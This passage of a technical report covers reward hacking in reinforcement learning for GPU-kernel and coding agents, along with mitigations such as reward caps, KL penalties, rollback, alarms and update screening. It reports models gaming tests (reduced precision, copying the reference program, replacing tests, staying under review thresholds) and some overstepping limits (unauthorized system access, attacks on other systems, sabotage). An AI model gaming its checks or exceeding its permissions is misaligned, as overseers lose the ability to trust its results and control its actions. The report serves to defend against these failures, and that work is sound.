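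### Limits based on the hardware

A developer can set a less arbitrary limit by calculating how fast the hardware could possibly run the task. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, do this for 235 GPU tasks. SOL stands for "speed of light", Nvidia's term for the best performance that its hardware allows. The minimum time is

T_SOL = max(operations / peak computing rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

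A kernel can't finish before the processor has done the arithmetic or before the memory has delivered the data, so the slower of the two sets the limit. If T_b is the time of an already optimized baseline and T_k is the new kernel's time, a correct kernel scores

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

If the limit is 50 and the baseline is 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Incorrect kernels score 0.

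This score also makes tasks easier to compare. Two kernels can each run 10 times as fast as the program they replace, but one may be close to the hardware limit while the other still takes more than 10 times the minimum time. A fixed cap on speedup would be the same for both.

A result faster than T_SOL prompts a review of both the kernel and the calculated limit, because the calculation can be wrong. It uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it may overlook shortcuts that depend on special structure in the data. For example, the limit for the matrix task in *CUDA-L1* could be too high if the calculation assumed a full multiplication.

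The benchmark's developers also ran an agent that tried to optimize every task. Their runtime checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 of its submissions (14.5%). The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was calculating with less numerical precision than the task required. Such a kernel actually runs faster because its calculation is easier, but its time may still be possible on the hardware, so a hardware limit would miss many of these cases.

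Lin and colleagues built the score to evaluate kernels, but developers could also use it as a training reward. The score would then need the same checks, especially since improvements near the limit raise it the most. In the example above, going from 100 to 75 adds 0.17, while going from 75 to 50 adds 0.33.

### Why bounded rewards still get hacked

A pass-or-fail reward is already bounded, yet models learn to hack it. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, the maximum reward for a rollout was 3.5, and the model still hacked on about 79% of evaluation attempts. A cap limits how far the reward for a hack can exceed the reward for an honest solution, but it doesn't make the hack's reward the lower of the two.

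A cap does not change the normalized advantages when one rollout succeeds and all the others fail with the same reward. In a group of eight, the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.47 whether its reward is 1 or 100. Caps therefore don't help on hard tasks where the only passing rollout is a hack, which is where GRPO reinforces hacks most strongly.

*Kevin* describes such a case. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to call or copy the reference program it was supposed to replace. Doing so gives a speedup of about 1 and a reward of about 1.3, so any cap low enough to reduce that reward would also remove the incentive to write faster kernels. Baronio and colleagues explain that the model rarely wrote a correct kernel, so the rollouts that hacked were probably the only ones with a positive reward. They switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to programs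 that used forbidden PyTorch operations.

Tehrani and colleagues also observed six types of hack with a bounded reward. Some programs called the standard operation and passed its result through a kernel that only copied it. Others defined a kernel and never used it. An undetected hack of this kind with a speedup of about 1 would earn 0.55, more than half the maximum reward. The researchers gave zero reward to programs with no reachable kernel and used GPT-5 to look for the remaining hacks.

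The model may also learn to stay below a limit. If developers review only speedups above 10, an exploit with a measured speedup of 5 escapes review and can still earn the full capped reward. Random audits of rollouts near the cap would help find such exploits.

### KL penalties

A cap sets the maximum reward for one result. A KL penalty instead limits how far the model's behaviour can move from that of a reference model. It subtracts β · K from the reward, where K is the divergence from the reference model and β sets the penalty's strength.

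The penalty can reduce overoptimization. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 in their dialogue experiments, the reward model's score fell and the win rate rose. But the penalty also applies to legitimate learning. Baronio and colleagues tried values of 0.001 and 0.01 to stop their model from producing nonsense late in training. Learning slowed without becoming more stable, so they set β to zero. Mahmud and colleagues followed them in setting it to zero.

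Simple hacks may also require too little divergence for a KL penalty to stop them. Raising the hack rate from 0.09% to 79%, as in the LeetCode runs, requires a divergence of at least about 5 nats per rollout. With β = 0.01 and a penalty on the total divergence, this minimum would subtract 0.05 points from the reward, while passing the tests adds 3. A much larger β might prevent the hack, but it would also make it harder to learn anything else that requires a similar divergence.

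A reward cap and a KL penalty can work together. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty alone may fail, and adding the cap ensures that the amount the model changes again limits how much reward it can gain. This limit already applies to an ordinary pass-or-fail hack, but the hack still gains a lot of reward for a modest change.

### Partial credit

Partial credit, such as a small reward for code that compiles, changes the lower end of the reward. It gives the model something to learn from when no rollout succeeds. *AMDKernelVault* uses it because correct kernels are rare early in training.

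A model rewarded for an intermediate step can learn to complete that step without solving the task. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded their model for kernels that compiled or ran, it produced kernels that compiled but did not necessarily work. *MusaCoder* reduces this risk by giving positive rewards only to kernels that are fully correct and break no rules. Mahmud and colleagues use a penalty of −2(1 − p) for a kernel that compiles and passes a share p of the tests. Passing more tests reduces the penalty but never turns it into a positive reward. However, the researchers also add a learned score for the code's structure, so an incorrect kernel's total reward can still be positive.

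Partial credit doesn't reduce the reward for a successful exploit. But if it helps the model learn to solve the task, it can make honest attempts more competitive and reduce the number of groups where a hack is the only success.

### Clipping the advantage

Developers can also limit the advantage after comparing the rollouts. This keeps one rollout from having too much influence on the update, but it doesn't correct the comparison. In the uncapped example, clipping advantages at 1.5 lowers the false result's advantage from 2.47 to 1.5. The advantage for the real speedup of 2 stays at −0.33, because the false result has already inflated the mean and the standard deviation.

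*CUDA-L1* clips rewards in a similar way:

r_smooth = clip((r − μ) / σ, −1.5, 1.5)

The researchers chose 1.5 because they consider a speedup of 1.5 a significant improvement. However, the formula applies this limit to a number of standard deviations, so the limit doesn't correspond to any fixed speedup.

They then normalize the rewards within each group again. If μ and σ also come from the group, the second normalization returns the false result in the example to 2.47 and leaves the real speedup of 2 at −0.32, so the clipping has almost no effect. If μ and σ come from a much larger set of rewards, the clipping acts more like an ordinary cap. It's safer to cap the raw measurement before calculating any averages.

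GRPO's own clipping term restrains only single updates, so many small updates in the same direction can still make a hack common.

### What a low cap costs

A cap removes the incentive to improve beyond it. If developers capped the eight example rewards at 1.5, the false result would tie with the honest speedups of 1.5 and 2 instead of ranking above them, but training would not reward the kernel with a speedup of 2 more than the one with a speedup of 1.5.

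Capping the reward loses the most when much of the value lies in rare, large improvements. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the size of very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped. GPU kernels have a milder version of this problem. In the final *CUDA-L1* results, three-quarters of the speedups were at or below 2.25, but the largest was 120. A cap of 3 would leave most of these results unchanged, but the reward for the best ones would be only slightly higher than for a speedup of 2.25.

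Tehrani and colleagues report a result that fits this concern. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the mean speedup over PyTorch's compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. They attribute this partly to a reward that did not strongly favour speed. The two averages also cover different problems, because the trained model solved more of the hard ones, where large speedups are less likely.

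Rewarding correctness alone would avoid timing exploits, but it would not train the agent to write faster code. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) calls a related failure "lazy optimization", in which a model produces trivially correct kernels that bring no meaningful speedup.

The right cap also depends on the baseline. Mahmud and colleagues compare GPU programs with ordinary sequential programs, where large gains are normal. Their trained model reached a mean speedup of 11 on one set of tasks, so a cap of 16 probably limited the reward on many of them. The same cap would rarely limit the reward for kernels whose baseline is code from an optimizing compiler.

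Developers can reasonably start by setting the cap for each type of task slightly above the best speedup that independent measurements have confirmed. They can give a result above the cap only the maximum reward until they have checked it, then raise the cap if the result is genuine. This keeps an unusual success from counting as a failure, though an exploit could still earn the maximum reward before developers review it.

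Developers should also log the raw measurements, because a capped reward can hide signs of reward hacking. An average raw speedup of 18 is suspicious, but with a cap of 3, the same run would show only a reward approaching 3, which could also come from genuine improvement.

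## Stopping a run and returning to an earlier checkpoint

Penalties, screening and caps all act while a run continues. If hacking spreads anyway, developers can discard the recent training and resume from an earlier checkpoint. This rollback loses honest progress along with the hacks and leaves the loophole open, so most of the work comes before and after it:

1. Before training, decide how much confirmed hacking will stop the run.
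2. When the alarm goes off, pause training and keep all rollouts and checkpoints.
3. Use strong checks to confirm that the flagged rollouts are hacks.
4. Search the saved rollouts for the first rise in the behaviour.
5. Choose a checkpoint from before that rise and test it.
6. Repair the environments that rewarded the behaviour.
7. Resume training from the chosen checkpoint.
8. Keep testing for the same behaviour.

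### Why a rollback needs a repair

Suppose the hack rate h in a run is 0.1% at step 40, 1% at step 60, 10% at step 80 and 50% at step 100. The odds of a hack, h / (1 − h), grow about tenfold every 20 steps.

If developers stop at step 100, restore the weights from step 40 and change nothing else, the hack rate returns to 0.1% with the same loophole open. At the same growth rate, it reaches 50% again about 60 steps later, after 160 steps of training in total. Going back further hardly helps. The hack rate at step 20 would have been about 0.01%, so restarting there would delay the return to 50% by 20 more steps, but would also mean repeating 20 more steps of training.

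Closing the loophole in only some environments helps more. If this halved the growth rate, hacking would take about 120 steps to return to 50% instead of 60.

### Setting the alarm in advance

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop a run because it can reach its maximum even if the model isn't improving. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with a verifier that checked only whether each explanation stated the right decision. Every rollout did, so the reward reached its maximum almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from. The model's true score fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714.

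An alarm should therefore depend on confirmed hacks in a random sample. The threshold of one half that Deng and colleagues use to define onset is useful for comparing runs, but it is too high for an alarm. In the example, an alarm set at that threshold would go off only at step 100.

Suppose instead that developers sample 50 rollouts per step, run the strong verifier on those that passed, and count the hacks over five steps (250 rollouts).

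| Hacks needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at a 0.1% hack rate | Chance at a 1% hack rate | Chance of at least one alarm in 100 steps at a constant 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 71% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 46% | 4% |

The last column shows why a threshold that looks strict for one sample may be too loose for a whole run. Requiring three hacks nearly eliminates alarms from a rare hack that isn't spreading, and it adds little delay when hacking spreads. In the example run, this rule has a better than 95% chance of raising an alarm by step 70.

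These figures assume independent rollouts, so the sample should come from many different tasks. Developers need a separate rule for hacks that a strong verifier can't detect, such as copied solutions. For example, they could stop the run when a reviewer confirms the same new hack in several unrelated environments.

### Pausing and confirming

A pause delays training but discards none of it, so it needs less evidence than a rollback. A developer can also pause only part of a run. In summer 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It resumed most reinforcement learning after adding a classifier for escape attempts, but kept some environments paused until people could review them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*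 reports that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies were responding to security incidents, but a developer who suspects reward hacking can pause training in the same way.

During the pause, someone has to confirm that the flagged rollouts are hacks. A faulty test can produce a cluster of false alarms, and rolling back in response would waste several days of training. If the strong verifier and a person who reads the rollouts both classify a few dozen cases from different tasks as hacks, that is probably enough evidence to return to an earlier checkpoint.

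### Dating the first rise

Once developers understand the hack, they can search the saved rollouts for it and plot how often it appears at each step. They should count failed attempts too. In Wu and Tang's runs, early attempts to replace the tests mostly failed, then became less frequent for a while before hacking became dominant. A checkpoint from that lull would appear free of hacking even though the model had already learned to try to replace the tests.

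If the logs contain too few rollouts to show when a rare behaviour began, developers can sample more from each candidate checkpoint, using the environment as it was before the repair. If 3,000 independent rollouts contain no hacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the hack rate is about 0.1%.

The choice of checkpoint also depends on how often the run saved its weights. If the rise began at step 55 and the run saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, the developers have to go back to step 40. Biddulph and Carroll saved checkpoints every 2, 5 or 10 steps in their three non-coding tasks, with shorter intervals where training converged more suddenly. Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of storage, so a practical compromise is to save often, keep all the recent checkpoints and delete some of the older ones. The recent checkpoints have to cover a longer period than the likely delay between the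 first rise and the alarm.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its reward

After a hack has spread, the checkpoint with the highest training reward is likely to be one of the worst to return to. Wang tested this with the small model that solved arithmetic problems after seeing a suggested answer. The experiment covered 39 runs with nine checkpoints each, and Wang measured the true accuracy of every checkpoint on 512 held-out responses. The table shows how far, on average, the selected checkpoint's accuracy fell below that of the best checkpoint in the same run.

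| How Wang chose the checkpoint | Verified responses | Average loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy reward | 0 | 12.9 |
| Verified results only | 64 | 6.8 |
| Proxy reward corrected by verified results | 64 | 2.8 |
| Proxy reward corrected by verified results | 1,024 | 0.8 |

With 64 checks in total, each checkpoint gets only seven. The corrected method does well with so few because it starts from the average proxy reward and uses the checks to estimate how wrong that average is. A more elaborate method, which dropped weak checkpoints early and used the remaining checks on the leading ones, did slightly worse, with a loss of 3.2 points at 64 checks.

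Most of the 39 runs used verified results in a way that prevented hacking, so the proxy was probably a much worse guide in the runs that did hack. In two of the three runs trained on the proxy alone, the best checkpoint was the model before any training.

These models were small, their answers were unusually easy to verify, and Wang was looking for the most accurate checkpoint. Someone planning a rollback also wants a checkpoint that rarely hacks, which may not be the most accurate one. In the example run, the model might solve more tasks at step 60 than at step 40, but it would hack ten times as often. If the repair is sound, the step 60 checkpoint could still be the better choice.

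### What to restore and what to keep

A checkpoint needs to include the optimizer's state as well as the weights. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, usually keeps running averages of past gradients. If developers restore old weights but keep the current averages, the first new updates will still partly depend on gradients from the discarded training.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on legal questions with a sequence of temporary extra rewards. When the system retires one of these rewards, it restores the weights, optimizer state, learning-rate schedule and step counter from the checkpoint that scored highest on a development set. It keeps the current record of retired rewards, because restoring the old record would make the run repeat the same phase. After a rollback for reward hacking, developers should similarly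 keep the repaired environments and improved monitors.

They also have to decide what to do with rollouts from the discarded period. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which documents a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, reports four rollbacks in which the developer returned to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and continued training it on all the data collected since. This reliably freed the robot's policy from habits it had become stuck in during continuous training.

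Reusing saved rollouts after returning to an earlier checkpoint could teach the model the hack again, because the rollouts still include the rewards given for the hacks. GRPO normally trains on fresh rollouts, so the main risk comes from any fine-tuning examples that developers have collected from the run. Developers should rescore these examples with the repaired environment and remove the hacks before reusing the rest.

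### Anthropic's rollback in February 2026

The best-documented rollback of a large production run is Anthropic's. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It also kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

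Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared. It also changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again.

A protected test suite would have missed both problems, because neither a comment addressed to a reviewer nor an unnecessary disclaimer changes whether a program works. The comments to reviewers had also spread beyond the environments where the model seems to have learned to write them, so repairing those environments would not have been enough to remove the habit.

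OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without any special prompting. Mythos Preview's imagined reviewer could be a sign of the same tendency, though Anthropic describes it only as an undesirable generalization.

Anthropic gives no rates for either behaviour before or after the rollback. It also had no second run that continued from the later checkpoint with the same repairs, so there is no way to tell how much the rollback contributed and how much the new environments did.

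The finished model's behavior is also weak evidence of whether the rollback worked. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, but said that it could still take concerning actions to get around obstacles. Too much else happened during training to attribute either finding to a three-day rollback.

### Continuing from the hacked model instead

No controlled study seems to have compared rollback with its alternatives for coding agents. But how GRPO calculates advantages gives some idea of what happens if developers keep the current weights and repair the environment, with or without also penalizing the learned hack.

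Suppose developers stop the example run at step 80, when 10% of rollouts are hacks. A group of 16 rollouts would then typically contain one or two hacks. The table uses the LeetCode rewards of 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure. After the repair, an attempted hack earns 0.5, or −2.5 if there is also a penalty.

| Group | Hack, repair only | Failure, repair only | Hack, repair and penalty | Failure, repair and penalty |
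|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest passes, 2 hacks, 10 failures | −0.56 | −0.56 | −1.82 | −0.20 |
| No honest passes, 2 hacks, 14 failures | 0 | 0 | −2.56 | +0.37 |

If the only change is to repair the loophole, an attempted hack gets the same advantage as an honest failure. Training still favours honest solutions where the model finds some. On a puzzle it can't solve, the group of attempts does nothing to discourage hacking, although updates from other puzzles may weaken the habit. So the habit could last longest on hard tasks, where hacking is most rewarding if another loophole turns up.

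A penalty discourages the hack in both groups, provided that developers can detect attempts. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, penalizing caught hacks removed an established habit of hacking within about ten steps, which is good evidence that this can work. When the problem is one known hack that a program can reliably recognize, this result is a strong argument against discarding days of training.

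Those experiments measured only one known hack and the accuracy of the solutions. A penalty on test replacement might leave a broader habit untouched, such as looking for ways to influence the grader, and a less reliable detector could train the model to conceal what it does. Rollback removes everything the model has learned since the checkpoint, so nobody has to describe it all first. It also lowers the hack rate at which training resumes. If a similar loophole remains open, a model that starts at 0.1% needs about 40 more steps to reach a given hack rate than one that starts at 10%.

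Returning to an earlier checkpoint also discards what the model has legitimately learned since then, and this loss grows the longer hacking goes unnoticed. Rollback therefore makes most sense when developers catch the problem early, or when the behaviour has already appeared outside the environments that rewarded it. If a simple, detectable hack has been present for weeks, repairing the environment and penalizing attempts is probably the better first step.

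### Does learned hacking spread to other misconduct?

Learning to hack can change how a model behaves on other tasks, which strengthens the case for discarding the weights. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about reward hacks and then trained it in vulnerable production coding environments. As the model learned to hack, it began to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nothing in training directly rewards the other misconduct.

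A replication with open models at the UK AI Security Institute had weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three known hacks. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

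Hacking was common, but other misconduct appeared inconsistently. The runs that learned to hack after training on the documents had average misalignment rates between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of this misalignment came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run.

The hacking doesn't fully account for these figures. The documents alone had made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, and an Olmo model trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

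In another experiment, researchers left out the documents and never told the models that hacks existed. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models learned to hack, but training produced essentially no broader misalignment. However, the models did hack more in some environments structurally different from those in training. In one of these, where a model could gain access to more processors than it was supposed to have, hacking increased steadily during training.

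*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026) may help explain the disagreement. The large Anthropic model it describes, which was trained on 80 hackable production environments, attacked other systems in simulated tests when there was a grader to satisfy or a high score to win. Where there was no clear grader, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

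These experiments are stronger evidence that hacking spreads to other scored tasks than that it makes a model generally malicious. Even the narrower effect makes it doubtful that repair alone is enough, since a model could apply the habit to a loophole nobody has found. Inoculation prompting is another way to limit the spread if hacking can't be prevented.

It's unclear how much of this applies to a run that developers stop early. The models in these experiments had hacked heavily, and Golechha and colleagues usually tested them just after hacking had peaked. A model whose hack rate has just reached 1% may have picked up very little.

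### Testing for recurrence

After the restart, developers can check whether the model still tends to hack by running every new checkpoint on an unrepaired copy of the environment and never training on the results. The repaired environment can't replace this test, because a low hack rate there mostly shows that the hack no longer works. Three or more hacks in 500 rollouts would be a useful warning. A checkpoint with a 1% hack rate would reach that threshold 88% of the time, while one still at the model's restart rate of 0.1% would reach it only about 1.4% of the time.

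These tests have to continue for longer than hacking originally took to spread, which in the example means well over 60 steps. Even then, hacking can return after it seems to have stopped. Golechha and colleagues saw several long runs in which the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. They don't know why. In the experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, where the loopholes remained open, adding a strongly worded ban on hacking partway through training lowered the hack rate only briefly.

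Developers should also look for the habit in other forms. For Mythos Preview, they would search for notes to any imagined reader, since a model could stop writing "reviewer" and address someone else. Some tests should include a visible score or grader. Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's 80-environment experiment, says the resulting model's misalignment was very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural evaluations.

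### Rejecting harmful updates before they happen

A rollback undoes harmful training. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead try to predict the harm and leave out the experience that would cause it. They tested the method on small grid-based games and simulated robots, using agents that learn from stored experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

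The method first trains the agent on experiences without hacks, so that it learns to predict which behaviour is valuable. It then handles a new experience as follows:

1. Make two temporary copies of the agent.
2. Train one copy for a fixed number of steps on the existing collection, and the other on the same collection plus the new experience.
3. Let both copies act, and score their behaviour with the original agent's current estimates of value.
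4. Add the experience to the collection only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well.

The score for a sequence of n actions is

G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1. R is the agent's learned prediction of the reward for action a in situation s, Q is its estimate of all the reward that will follow, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. R and Q stay fixed during the comparison, so a hack can't raise its own score by changing the standard.

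In one game, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives an unintended bonus of 5 points. An agent that trains on the bonus learns to keep returning to that cell and pushes the box the wrong way. The original estimates give this behaviour a low score, so the method discards the experience.

Across four games and three robot tasks, with ten random seeds each, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary training led to reward hacking. The researchers also prove that if the estimated scores are never wrong by more than ε, the method rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.

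Checking the agent after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking. One step hardly changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the agent's estimates already favour the hack. Discarding rejected experiences worked better than replacing their rewards with large penalties. The penalties kept the temporary copies from learning the hack, so the comparison no longer showed what the experience would lead to.

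A simpler method, which freezes the reward predictions after the initial training and does not compare copies, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where those predictions contained errors, so the full method is mainly useful when the initial data are imperfect.

The method needs initial experience without hacks and fails if the agent already values the hack. For example, it would not have stopped the boat that collected power-ups instead of racing if the agent had learned early that power-ups were valuable. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long, even though the method checked only experiences with surprising rewards.

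Training two copies of a large language model for every surprising rollout would take far too much computing power, but developers could apply the same idea to whole batches of new environments. Before adding a batch to a production run, they could train one copy of the model with it and one without it for a few dozen steps, then compare the two using strong checks and searches for hacks. In the example run, 20 steps would raise the hack rate from 0.1% to 1%, which a few thousand rollouts could easily detect. Discovering the problem this way would use much less computing power than discovering it three days into a production run, but the method has not been tested on coding agents.
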